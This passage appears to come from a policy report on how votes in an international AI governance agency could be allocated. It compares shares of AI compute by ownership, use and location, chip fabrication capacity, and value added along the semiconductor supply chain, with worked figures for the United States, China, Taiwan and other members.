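The main public source on ownership is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch first estimates how many chips each maker has sold, mostly from the makers' revenue, and then allocates them to owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Because many inputs are uncertain, Epoch runs its calculation repeatedly with different plausible values and reports the median and a range that excludes the top and bottom 5% of results. For Google's own TPU chips, for example, the range is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

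Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. Epoch AI puts the combined share of Chinese companies at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and any computing power they rented abroad. Under an ownership formula, the United States would get about five times as many votes from Google's chips as China would get from the chips of all Chinese companies.

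The remaining 24% is harder to assign, though some of it belongs to other American companies. The developer xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000 H100-equivalents in its two main data centres at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is about 3% of the roughly 20 million that chipmakers had sold by then, a round figure slightly below the 22 million calculated earlier but within the margin of error. Adding xAI brings the American share to 74% and leaves 21% with owners whose nationality the published totals do not give, including smaller American cloud companies as well as foreign ones.

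The agency would need a rule for this 21%, and the choice matters a great deal:

| Treatment of the unassigned 21% | United States | China | Other twelve members |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it belongs to the other twelve | 74% | 5% | 21% |
| The agency leaves it out of the total | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| All of it is American | 95% | 5% | 0% |

Leaving out the unassigned chips has almost the same effect as giving them all to the United States. Members whose companies are too small for Epoch to list would get no votes. If smuggled chips counted for China, its share would be about 8% at Epoch's median estimate.

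Richardson and colleagues' data help narrow the range. They searched for data-centre projects in 193 countries and found 775 outside the United States, existing or planned, worth $360 billion. By value, American companies operated 48% of these projects and 56% of those with reported AI uses. If American companies own everything in the United States and 56% of the compute in the twelve members other than China, the American share is 72 + 0.56 × 18, or about 82%. Another 25% of the AI projects' value had no identified operator. If all of those operators were American, the share would be about 87%.

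An American share of 82 to 87% is therefore a reasonable but rough central range. Operators do not always own the chips, the researchers stopped collecting data in 2024, and some of the projects may never open. The researchers also used investment as a proxy for computing power, although costs vary between countries.

Epoch's definition of ownership would cause problems in a treaty. It credits chips to the company that appears to control them, without strict legal or financial criteria. This makes sense for research, but outside investors or the site's developer own part of some data centres, and each government would argue for the definition that favoured its own companies. The dates are also imprecise, because chipmakers often record a sale when they deliver to a server assembler, weeks or months before the chips are in use.

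A flow formula, which counts only newly added compute, would change little. The five companies' share of the world's compute rose from 63% to 71% between early 2024 and the end of 2025. If the total grew about 3.3-fold a year, as Emberson found, they must have acquired about 72% of what was added. China's share has fallen over time, so it would get less than 5% under a flow formula.

### Who uses the chips

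Most of the big owners of computing power also rent it out, so ownership is a poor guide to who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch credits these chips to the cloud company. This affects national votes only when the cloud company and its customer are from different countries, and usually both are American.

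In principle, national use follows from ownership once the agency knows about rentals:

U_i = O_i + A_i − L_i

Here U_i is the computing power that member *i*'s companies use, O_i is what they own, A_i is what they rent from foreign owners, and L_i is what they rent out to foreigners. In the Malaysian example, US companies own 700,000 chips and rent out 100,000, so they use 600,000. Chinese companies own 100,000 and rent another 100,000, so they use 200,000. If every country is a member and no chips stand idle, rentals cancel out across the agency and total use equals total ownership.

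Finding A and L is the hard part. The best evidence on use covers individual developers rather than countries. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10 to 15% of the compute in operation. Epoch started from OpenAI's disclosed data-centre capacity of 1.9 gigawatts and converted it into computing power using the specifications of the chips OpenAI probably had. As a check, Epoch divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by plausible rental prices and got a broadly similar answer. Anthropic probably used more than a million H100-equivalents and xAI 600,000 to 700,000.

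Together these three developers used around 20 to 30% of the operating total, and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta used perhaps another 15%. All five are American, so the United States would get at least about 35% of the votes by use. Much of the rest must be American too, including the systems that choose advertisements and posts for Google's and Meta's users. But Epoch's estimates do not break down the users of more than half of the world's compute, while only about a fifth has no assigned owner, so a formula based on use would start with many more votes unassigned than one based on ownership.

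A count by use would also have a smaller total, because it would leave out chips that have been sold but not yet installed. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six.

If the United States used eight times as much compute as China, and the other twelve members used 18% (their share by location), the United States would have 73% of the votes and China 9%. The ratio between the two countries is about seven to one by location and about sixteen to one by ownership. Chinese companies probably use more compute than is recorded in the ownership data. Smuggled chips alone, at Epoch's median estimate, would account for most of the difference between China's 5% share by ownership and the 9% in this example.

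"Use" also needs a definition. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, on chips that OpenAI does not control. Counting those chips would add around 25% to OpenAI's total. Both companies are American, so national vote shares would not change. But Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that data centres full of American chips also run Chinese models. If a German company runs a Chinese model on an American cloud service, the developer is Chinese and the customer is German. Counting the customer seems closer to the ordinary meaning of use. But this rule would also give India votes for the American chips that serve Indian users, and the agency would have to trace billions of requests.

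### Chinese rentals abroad

Chinese companies have been able to legally rent computing power in other countries that runs on advanced chips American export controls stop them from buying. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency was mapping these rentals in August 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the gap in the rules.

Epoch's figure of just over 5% for China leaves out all computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. To add five percentage points to China's share at the end of 2025, these companies would have had to rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad, roughly as much as Anthropic was using. In mid-2026 they would have needed more than two million, because the world's total computing power had doubled.

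Nvidia has since moved to limit the practice. Downing (2026) reported in November, in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, that the company had set its overseas cloud partners a 51% non-Chinese quota. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes the quota as a share of revenue. A partner that only just complied could still earn 49% of its revenue from Chinese customers. If the quota applied to the Malaysian data centre alone, and revenue tracked computing power, the Chinese developer could keep 49,000 of its 100,000 chips. Nvidia's commercial policy would then reduce China's vote share by use from 20% to 14.9%, just too low for a sole veto when decisions need 85% of the vote.

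Votes by use can shift quickly with the rental market. In *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*, Stan (2026) reports that by late November, data centres in Asia were looking for American customers as new US chip rules took effect and rental prices for Nvidia's B300 chips fell. If those customers replaced Chinese ones, votes by use would pass from China to the United States, while votes by location or owner would stay the same because no chips would be moved or sold.

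### Territory, cloud provider and chip supplier

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, distinguish three kinds of national control over computing power, based on how much of it is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. None of the three covers who uses the computing power. A voting rule could also be based on who supplies the chips, in which case Nvidia's chips would count for the United States regardless of where they were or who had bought them.

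The researchers examined nine large cloud companies, three each from the United States, China and Europe, which together have about 70% of the global market. They counted cloud regions, meaning clusters of linked data centres. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 regions in 33 countries had AI chips. The breakdown by territory comes from the same article, and the breakdown by operator comes from the NZ Herald. The percentages show how votes would fall if each region carried one vote.

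| | Regions on its territory | Regions its companies operate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 (20%) | 87 (66%) |
| China | 22 (17%) | 39 (30%) |
| European Union (by territory) or Europe (by operator) | 27 (20%) | 6 (5%) |
| All other countries | 57 (43%) | 0 |

These percentages don't indicate real vote shares, because regions differ greatly in size. The United States has only 20% by territory here, against 72% by computing power. The difference between the columns is more informative. Countries outside the three groups host 43% of the regions, but their companies operate none. This is partly because the researchers chose no cloud company from India, Japan or the Gulf. That choice is unlikely to explain most of the gap, since American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance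 Report 2025* (2025).

Votes would be even more concentrated if they were allocated by supplier. Only the United States and China have domestic suppliers of AI chips, and American companies account for more than 95% of the supply, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a summary of the Oxford research. The United States would therefore have more than 95% of the votes, China would have the rest, and other members would have none. China's share would be small even though Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power there, because Chinese-owned chips of all makes are a small part of the world total.

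Countries that host computing power but have few cloud companies of their own lose the most votes when an agency stops counting that power by location. In Richardson and colleagues' data, domestic companies operated only 19% of AI projects outside the United States, measured by value. On that basis, the twelve members other than the United States and China would keep about 3 of their 18 percentage points of the vote under an ownership rule, or 8 if they were also credited with every project that had no identified operator. American companies were the only operators with recorded investment in 26 countries, and Chinese companies were the only ones in eight.

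Malaysia and the Gulf states are the members most likely to object, to the extent that foreigners own the data centres there. India, Taiwan and South Korea may lose less. Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of projects in such countries with no identifiable American or Chinese operator, though the operators were not necessarily local.

China gets about 10% by location, 5 to 8% by ownership and less than 5% by supplier, so it should prefer location or use. The United States, by contrast, gains from an ownership rule and even more from a supplier rule. A use rule could suit countries that rent computing power from foreign clouds instead of building data centres, but it would not help a country that only provides land and electricity.

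### Which rule an agency could verify

A rule based on where chips are located is the easiest to check, because host governments can inspect chips on their own territory. Much of the literature on governing AI through computing power, including *Compute North vs. Compute South* by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, is based on that power. Countries do not yet track their own capacity systematically, but the OECD's *The geography of AI compute* presents a method for estimating where public cloud compute is. The method would miss private data centres such as xAI's, so the agency would still need declarations and visits.

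Verifying ownership would require auditors more than inspectors. The accounts of five companies would cover 71% of the world's compute, and auditors could compare them with the chipmakers' sales records. Auditing small owners would take far more work per chip. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 53% of their projects, although an agency with legal powers would do better than researchers searching the web. Companies could also move votes by setting up subsidiaries in friendly countries, unless the treaty required each chip to be traced to the ultimate parent company.

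Use is the hardest to verify. The records belong to cloud companies, which have commercial reasons to keep their customers' identities private, and a customer may be renting on behalf of someone else. Richardson and colleagues suggest that data-centre operators could act as record-keepers for governments, but the agency would then depend mainly on American companies to report the usage that determines China's vote share.

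A single contract can also change the user of an entire site. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. If the tenant had been foreign, the deal would have moved about 1.5% of the votes, based on the stock at the end of 2025. Governments could exploit this by paying their companies to rent spare capacity just before a count. Averaging use over a year would make that more expensive, but the agency would need a year of billing records from every large cloud company.

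## Votes by chip fabrication capacity

A cloud company can change who uses a data centre by signing a contract, but nobody can move a chip factory, and new ones take years to build. SEMI, the trade association for companies that supply chip factories, expects installed capacity worldwide to grow by 5% in 2026 (*World Fab Forecast*, 2026), whereas AI computing power has been growing more than threefold a year. Votes by factory capacity would therefore change much more slowly than votes by compute.

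East Asia would get most of these votes. China would get the largest share if every chip factory counted, but Taiwan would get nearly all the votes if only factories that make AI processors counted.

### Wafers and process nodes

Chipmakers print many copies of a chip on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cut the wafer into individual chips. They measure a factory's capacity in wafer starts per month, the maximum number of wafers it can process in a month. According to the OECD's *The chip landscape*, this measure does not account for the type of chip, its size or the proportion of chips that work.

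Wafers also come in different sizes, mostly 6, 8 and 12 inches across. A 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so analysts convert everything to 8-inch equivalents:

E = W × (d / 8)²

Here W is the number of wafers and d is their diameter in inches. A factory that processes 40,000 twelve-inch wafers a month has a capacity of 90,000 in 8-inch equivalents, the same as one that processes 90,000 eight-inch wafers. Without the conversion, the second factory would count for more than twice as many votes for the same area of silicon.

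Leaving out smaller wafers can also change the ranking. SEMI (2023), which counted only 12-inch wafers, forecast that China would have 25% of capacity in 2026, South Korea 23% and Taiwan 21%. Taiwan is ahead of South Korea when all wafer sizes are included.

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. It is named by a length in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area. The OECD notes that below about 14 nm the names reflect changes in transistor design and marketing as much as shrinking features. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) reports that Intel and Samsung brought 2 nm devices to market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third. A formula that counted only 2 nm chips already on sale would have given Taiwan no votes that spring, even though it was making most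 of the world's AI processors.

"Leading edge" has no fixed meaning. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) uses the term for logic chips at 5 nm or smaller, and "advanced" for anything below 10 nm. The Taiwanese research firm TrendForce starts its advanced category at 16/14 nm, and the OECD starts at just under 20 nm. Shares based on different cut-offs cannot go into the same calculation.

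### All wafer capacity

SEMI (2024) forecasts 2025 capacity for every region in 8-inch wafer equivalents. Each region's vote share is its capacity divided by the total of 33.7 million wafers a month.

| Region | Capacity, million wafers a month | Vote share |
|---|---|---|
| China | 10.1 | 30.0% |
| Taiwan | 5.8 | 17.2% |
| South Korea | 5.4 | 16.0% |
| Japan | 4.7 | 13.9% |
| Americas | 3.2 | 9.5% |
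| Europe and the Middle East | 2.7 | 8.0% |
| Southeast Asia | 1.8 | 5.3% |

The forecast seems to have been accurate. On these figures, China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Americas have 86.6% of capacity. The OECD found that the same four Asian economies and the United States had 87% in September 2025.

China's share is the least certain. Chinese companies disclose little, and the OECD thinks its own data undercount them. Even so, in *The Chip Landscape*, Kotasthane (2025) reads China's total from the OECD's charts as 12 to 13 million wafers a month, well above SEMI's 10.1 million. The research firm Yole Group has lower figures. In *The $500 billion fab race*, its analyst Cambou (2025) put China at about 21% in mid-2025, level with South Korea and still behind Taiwan. Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Foundry Industry 2026* (2026) put it above 26% for 2025. Growth cannot explain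 a gap of that size, so the two figures probably cover different sets of factories.

Older figures from the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group put the countries in much the same order. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser et al., 2024) gives China 24% of capacity in 2022, Taiwan 18%, South Korea and Japan 17% each, and the United States 10%. These figures exclude very small factories and wafers under 8 inches.

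New construction is unlikely to change the ranking quickly. SEMI expects world capacity to grow 5% in 2026, and even if all of that growth were in China, its share would rise only from 30% to 33.3%.

The order does change if the agency counts only foundries, which make chips for other companies. This leaves out memory makers and most companies that manufacture their own designs. Evertiq's *Taiwan's foundry capacity share projected to decline to 41%* cites TrendForce figures showing that Taiwan had 46% of foundry capacity in 2023, China 26%, South Korea 12%, the United States 6% and Japan 2%. Japan's share is small because few of its many factories make chips for outside customers.

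Total wafer capacity is a poor measure of a country's importance to AI, because most chips go into cars, phones, appliances and power supplies. SEMI (2025) forecast that factories worldwide could process 982,000 twelve-inch wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2025. That is 2.2 million in 8-inch equivalents, or less than 7% of the total. China's lead comes from older technology. The OECD credits China with logic capacity of 4.23 million wafers a month at 20 nm and above, and only 0.39 million below 20 nm.

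### Leading-edge logic

For logic below 20 nm, the OECD puts capacity in September 2025 at 1.55 million wafers a month in Taiwan and 0.84 million in the United States. Kotasthane reads South Korea's capacity from the charts as 0.39 million, the same as China's. The OECD also counts 48 factories that can make such chips, with an average capacity of 72,000 wafers a month, for a world total of about 3.46 million. Taiwan then has 45% of the votes, the United States 24%, and China and South Korea 11% each. Other countries, including Japan, have the remaining 8% or so.

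The three sources give very different results. TrendForce's *Foundry Capacity Market Share of Advanced Process to Decline in Taiwan, Korea* (2024) covers only foundries, while Varadarajan and colleagues cover all chipmakers but start at a smaller node.

| Definition | Source and year of data | Taiwan | South Korea | United States | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic below 20 nm, all makers | OECD, 2025 | 45% | 11% | 24% | 11% | Part of the other 8% |
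| Foundry capacity at 16/14 nm and below | TrendForce, 2024 | 66% | 11% | 10% | 9% | Part of the other 4% |
| Logic below 10 nm, all makers | Varadarajan and colleagues, 2022 | 69% | 31% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Taiwan is first in every row, but the American share ranges from zero to 24%. Intel probably explains most of the difference between the OECD and TrendForce figures, because its American factories mainly make its own processors and a foundry count excludes most of that capacity.

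The United States gets no votes because the formula counts only capacity below 10 nm. Varadarajan and colleagues put the US share of 10 to 22 nm capacity in 2022 at 28%, compared with 40% for Taiwan. A treaty with a 22 nm cut-off would have given the United States a substantial share of the votes.

The 2022 figures are also out of date. TSMC's first Arizona factory had entered mass production by March 2025, according to *US on track for 22% of advanced node manufacturing by 2030* (2025), and Intel now sells 2 nm chips. China's figure of zero is outdated too. Cambou infers from an interview with Huawei's chief executive that some Chinese manufacturers are only one generation behind TSMC and Samsung.

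Taiwan's lead grows if only capacity using the newest equipment counts. Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* reports TrendForce figures for 2023 that give Taiwan 68% of foundry capacity at 16/14 nm and below, but 80% of the capacity that uses EUV lithography. The EUV share is closer to what AI needs, since the OECD's data class AI processors with the chips below 6 nm that require EUV.

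The treaty would have to specify logic chips as well as a process node, because South Korea would probably get the most votes if all chips below 22 nm counted. Almost 80% of South Korea's capacity is between 6 and 22 nm, but most of it makes memory. Based on SEMI's total for the country, the 6 to 22 nm share is about 4.3 million wafers a month, nearly three times Taiwan's capacity for logic below 20 nm.

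### Capacity and output

Installed capacity is what a factory could process if it ran at full speed all month. Its output of working chips depends on three more numbers:

Q = W × u × n × y

Here W is wafer starts per month, u is the proportion of capacity in use, n is the number of chips that fit on a wafer, and y is the yield, or the proportion of chips that work. Multiplying Q by the computing power of each chip gives output in H100-equivalents.

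Suppose two countries can each process 100,000 wafers a month and make the same chip. One uses 90% of its capacity with a yield of 80%, so it gets working chips from the equivalent of 72,000 wafers. The other uses 60% with a yield of 40% and gets the equivalent of 24,000. Allocating votes by capacity gives them equal shares, but allocating by output gives the first country 75% and the second 25%.

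Large gaps of this kind are likely. Yole Group reports that utilisation has fallen well below its pandemic peak and expects it to recover only gradually, because companies are adding capacity faster than demand is growing. Sales differ from capacity even more. TSMC took 69.9% of the world's foundry revenue in 2025 and Samsung took about 7%, or $12.6 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). But all of Taiwan's foundries together had 46% of the world's foundry capacity in 2023. A wafer of 3 nm processors sells for far more than a wafer of simple power chips, but a capacity formula gives both the same number of votes.

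Capacity is easier to verify than output. Inspectors can visit a factory and count its machines, and Yole Group already uses satellite images to assess sites under construction. Output also depends on utilisation and yield, which are commercial secrets that a company could misreport. But a capacity formula would reward governments that subsidised idle factories, and China could gain votes from older plants that make nothing for AI.

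### AI processors and Huawei

Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* traces the AI processors of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in 2024 and 2025 to TSMC's 3 to 5 nm processes. Together with Huawei, these companies supply the large majority of the world's AI computing power. TSMC and Chinese factories working for Huawei therefore make most AI processors. If votes depend on the number of AI processors made, South Korea and Japan get almost none, apart from votes for any chips that their factories make for smaller designers.

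Huawei's exact volumes are uncertain, but its share must be small. Epoch estimates Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even if Nvidia were the only other supplier, Huawei would have less than 4/104, or about 3.8%, of the total. If Nvidia supplied 60% of the non-Huawei total, Huawei's share would be below about 2.3%. A rough figure of 3% for China seems reasonable, though Chinese designers that Epoch does not track would add to it.

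The upper limit for Huawei is about 850,000 H100-equivalents in a half-year like the first half of 2026, when the world added about 22 million.

The choice of unit also affects China's share. Cambou points out that Chinese chips need more silicon to make up for less advanced processes. If Huawei got half as much computing power from each wafer as TSMC's customers do, China would have 3% of the votes by computing power but about 6% by wafers.

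The two capacity formulas do not count Huawei's production separately, because China's total already includes the factories that make its chips. Under an output formula based on location, Huawei's chips count for China only if a Chinese factory processed the wafers. If TSMC made the silicon and a Chinese company assembled the finished processor, the votes would go to Taiwan.

The split between Taiwan and the United States is harder to estimate because it depends on how many AI processors TSMC makes in Arizona. If China makes 3% of AI processors and TSMC makes the rest, each tenth of TSMC's AI production that moves from Taiwan to Arizona shifts almost ten percentage points of vote share to the United States.

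A move on that scale would not take many factories, because AI processors require few wafers. Nvidia's recent AI processors each combine two pieces of silicon, each about 800 square millimetres, and have about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. Around 60 such pieces fit on a 12-inch wafer, enough for 30 processors or 75 H100-equivalents if all the pieces work. At that rate, the 22 million H100-equivalents added in the first half of 2026 required about 290,000 wafers, or 49,000 a month. Defects would raise the number of wafers somewhat.

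For comparison, SEMI forecast a capacity of 1.16 million twelve-inch wafers a month at 7 nm and below for 2026. AI processors would use only 4 to 6% of that, and well under 1% of the world's total wafer capacity. The average advanced-logic factory in the OECD's data can process 32,000 twelve-inch wafers a month. One factory of that size, with the right process and no other customers, could make about half of the world's AI processors. TSMC could therefore shift dozens of percentage points between two members by choosing which factory filled Nvidia's orders, which would make votes by AI processor output much less stable than votes by capacity.

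### Factory location and company headquarters

A headquarters rule credits each factory to the country where its owner is based. For total wafer capacity, this would probably change the largest vote shares little, because the OECD finds that domestic companies own most of the capacity in each of the five largest economies. Japan would still lose votes to the United States for the factories of Micron, one of the five largest manufacturers in Japan, and China would lose votes to South Korea for Samsung's memory chip production. Singapore and Malaysia would lose the most, because foreign companies built most of their factories.

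The effect is easier to estimate for logic below 20 nm, where the OECD counts 48 factories, so one of average size is worth 2.1 percentage points of the vote. Suppose TSMC has one such factory in Arizona and Samsung has one in Texas. Moving their votes to Taiwan and South Korea would cut the American share from 24% to 20% and raise Taiwan's to 47% and South Korea's to 13%. The United States would also gain the votes for Intel's factories in Ireland and Israel. These probably make up much of the 8% that belongs to other countries, so the American share could be anywhere from 20 to 28%.

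The choice between counting capacity by location and by company headquarters will matter more as TSMC and Samsung expand abroad. Van Gerven reports a TrendForce forecast that the United States will have 17% of advanced foundry capacity in 2027, and that TSMC and Samsung will own more than half of that US capacity. Counted by headquarters, the American share would then be below 8.5%.

Sony, Denso and Toyota are partners in TSMC's factory in Kumamoto, Japan, so the treaty could either credit the whole factory to Taiwan or divide it according to each company's stake. Varadarajan and colleagues estimated that Japan had no logic capacity from 10 to 22 nm in 2022, so a headquarters rule would credit Taiwan with much of whatever Japan has gained since then. Japan would keep the capacity of Rapidus, a Japanese start-up that is setting up 2 nm production in Hokkaido.

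For AI processors, Taiwan gets about 97% of the votes, China 3% and the United States almost none, regardless of where TSMC's factories are. Under the supplier rule, the United States had more than 95%. The two rules count nearly all the same chips, which Nvidia supplies and TSMC makes.

### The Netherlands and the Gulf states

The Netherlands gets very little from any of these formulas because making equipment for chip factories does not count as fabrication, even though the most advanced factories all depend on ASML's machines. The whole European Union has a capacity of about 2 million wafers a month, or 6% of SEMI's world total, which includes factories in Germany, France, Italy, Ireland and Austria. Factories for older chips process 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month on average, so the Netherlands would need at least seven of them to reach 1% of the votes. It has no share of AI processor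 output.

A headquarters rule could help the Netherlands a little, depending on how the treaty defines headquarters. The chipmaker STMicroelectronics is incorporated in the Netherlands, has its legal headquarters in Switzerland and runs factories in Singapore, France and Italy. Commercial databases usually list it as Swiss or Italian. If the treaty defined headquarters as the place of incorporation, the Netherlands would get votes for all of these factories.

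The UAE and Saudi Arabia get no votes by location, because neither has a large chip factory in operation. Counting by ownership could change this for the UAE. When the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries listed its shares in 2021, the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala kept a large majority. Assigning votes to the ultimate parent's country would have given the UAE votes for the company's factories in New York and Dresden.

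### Vote shares under the three versions

The shares in the table are calculated from the published data above. The wafer column uses SEMI's forecast for 2025, with the Americas standing in for the United States, and the logic columns use the OECD's data for September 2025. The columns for AI processors assume that Huawei supplies 3% of the world's output in 2026 and, purely for illustration, that TSMC makes a tenth of its AI processors in Arizona.

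| Member | All wafers, by location | Logic below 20 nm, by location | Logic below 20 nm, by headquarters | AI processors, by location | AI processors, by headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 17% | 45% | 47% | 87% | 97% |
| South Korea | 16% | 11% | 13% | About 0% | About 0% |
| China | 30% | 11% | 11% | 3% | 3% |
| Japan | 14% | Part of "All others" | Part of "All others" | About 0% | About 0% |
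| United States | 9% | 24% | 20–28% | 10% | About 0% |
| Netherlands | Probably under 1% | About 0% | About 0% | 0% | 0% |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All others | 13% | 8% | Up to 8% | About 0% | About 0% |

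## Votes by share of the whole chip supply chain

Wafer fabrication accounts for only about a fifth of the value that the chip industry adds. A formula that counts factories therefore leaves out most of the industry, including the companies that design chips and the ones that build the machines inside the factories. A supply-chain formula would give members credit for every stage:

v_i = Σ_k s_k × c_ik

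Here s_k is the weight of stage *k*, c_ik is member *i*'s percentage share of that stage, and Σ_k is the sum over all stages. The weights add up to 1. A member with half of a stage weighted 0.12 gets six percentage points of the vote from that stage.

The choice of weights can greatly change a country's share of the votes. The Netherlands could have about 3% or 25%, and Taiwan could have 11% or 39%.

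### The stages and their main suppliers

Chip designers lay out circuits with electronic design automation (EDA) software and license ready-made blocks of circuitry, known as core IP. Factories print the design on wafers, using equipment and materials from other companies. Packaging plants then cut up the wafers, test the chips and enclose them. Isaacs (2025), in *Testimony of David Isaacs*, told the US Senate that a typical factory has 1,200 multimillion-dollar machines and that chipmaking uses hundreds of different materials.

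Varadarajan and colleagues estimated the weight of each stage and each region's share of that stage for 2022. "Other chips" are mainly analog chips and single components, such as those that manage power.

| Stage | Weight | US | China | Taiwan | South Korea | Japan | EU | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDA and core IP | 3% | 68% | <1% | 3% | <1% | <1% | 25% | 3% |
| Design of logic chips | 30% | 65% | 5% | 11% | 3% | 4% | 9% | 4% |
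| Design of memory chips | 9% | 25% | 3% | 4% | 60% | 7% | <1% | <1% |
| Design of other chips | 17% | 41% | 9% | 5% | 4% | 18% | 17% | 6% |
| Manufacturing equipment | 12% | 47% | 3% | <1% | 3% | 26% | 18% | 2% |
| Materials | 5% | 9% | 18% | 28% | 18% | 12% | 6% | 10% |
| Wafer fabrication | 19% | 10% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 17% | 8% | 7% |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 6% | 3% | 30% | 28% | 9% | 6% | 3% | 20% |

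These figures cover chips of every kind, and the shares for AI chips are often more lopsided. American companies have 65% of logic design but supply more than 95% of AI chips. Nvidia is by far the largest of these companies. Its share of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that chip designers use rose from roughly 45% at the start of 2024 to more than 75% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

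Newer figures for the equipment stage come from *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a book on Taiwan's chip industry that lists the ten largest equipment makers by revenue in the third quarter of 2025. ASML had 25.1% of the group's revenue, the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research had 19.4% and 15.2%, and Tokyo Electron of Japan had 12.2%. By country, the United States had 44%, the Netherlands 28%, Japan 24% and China 4%.

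A list of only ten companies understates Japan's share, because Japan has many medium-sized equipment makers. The same book covers the top twenty companies in 2024, half of which are Japanese. It puts Japan's share of the twenty companies' sales at 20.8%, but its figures for the ten Japanese companies add up to 26.9%, close to the 26% in the table above.

Votes for equipment have to depend on who makes the machines, because counting purchases would give China a much larger share. China bought 30% of the world's chipmaking equipment in the first quarter of 2026, several times the share it produced.

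Japan's 12% understates its position in materials. Four Japanese companies have about three-quarters of the market for high-end photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to print circuits, and a near-monopoly on those for EUV lithography. Japan's Shin-Etsu and Sumco lead in blank silicon wafers. *Nem EUA nem China* (Laranjeira, 2026) reports that one Japanese company supplies more than 95% of another material essential to advanced chips.

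The table has no row for HBM, which only three companies make: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Epoch tracks who buys HBM but does not break down production by company. In memory design as a whole, South Korea had 60% and the United States had 25% in 2022, a ratio of about 70 to 30. The calculations below use that ratio for HBM, but South Korea's true share could well be higher.

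Chip packaging includes ordinary packaging and a more advanced process that AI processors need. In ordinary packaging, the ten largest independent companies took in $41.6 billion in 2024. Taiwanese companies had 54% of that, led by ASE with 44.6%, while Chinese companies had 29% and the American company Amkor had 15%. The advanced process places the processor and its memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC's version, CoWoS, is the industry standard, and TSMC controls essentially all of the capacity for it, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. The revenue figures exclude TSMC because they cover only independent packaging companies.

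### Weights set by value added

Value added is the value of what a company produces minus what it spends on energy, materials and services from others. If a design company pays a factory $30 to make a processor and sells it for $100, the design company's value added is $70. If the agency used sales instead, it would count the $30 twice, once for the factory and once for the designer.

With the weights in the table, the American vote share is:

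0.03 × 68 + 0.30 × 65 + 0.09 × 25 + 0.17 × 41 + 0.12 × 47 + 0.05 × 9 + 0.19 × 10 + 0.06 × 3 = 38.9

The rounded weights add up to 101%, so dividing the result by 1.01 gives 38.5%. Varadarajan and colleagues, working from unrounded data, put the American share of the whole chain at 38%. Japan and South Korea have 12% each, Taiwan, China and the EU have 11% each, and all other countries together have 5%.

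Logic design provides half of the American votes. Wafer fabrication is China's largest source, providing about two-fifths of its votes, although most of that capacity makes older types of chip.

There is no separate figure for the Netherlands, but its share of the equipment market gives a rough estimate. If Dutch companies held all of the EU's 18% share of equipment, the Netherlands would get about 2% of the votes. If their share were closer to the 26% of sales that ASML and ASM International had in 2024, it would get about 3%. Dutch chip designers such as NXP would add a little more.

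The shares are from 2022, and the industry has boomed since then. American companies had 53.4% of world chip sales in 2025, their highest share since 1984, according to *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026). But the 2022 table already implies an American share of 51% across the three design rows, which are also based on revenue by headquarters. Design carries 56% of the weight, so the increase would add only one or two points to the American vote share. Updating the weights could change the vote shares more, if logic and memory have grown faster than other chips.

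Most of the "other chips" have little to do with AI, so an agency might drop that row. Doing so would hardly change the overall picture. The United States would still have 38%, South Korea would rise to about 13% and Taiwan to 12%, and Japan would fall to 11%.

The table also mixes two attribution rules, crediting design, equipment and materials to the country where the company is headquartered, but fabrication and packaging to the country where the plant is. All of ASML's votes therefore go to the Netherlands, while TSMC's Arizona factory counts for the United States. If the agency went by where the work is done throughout, the United States would probably gain, because Dutch and Japanese equipment makers do a lot of their manufacturing and research there, as Isaacs notes.

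### Equal weights for stages that are hard to replace

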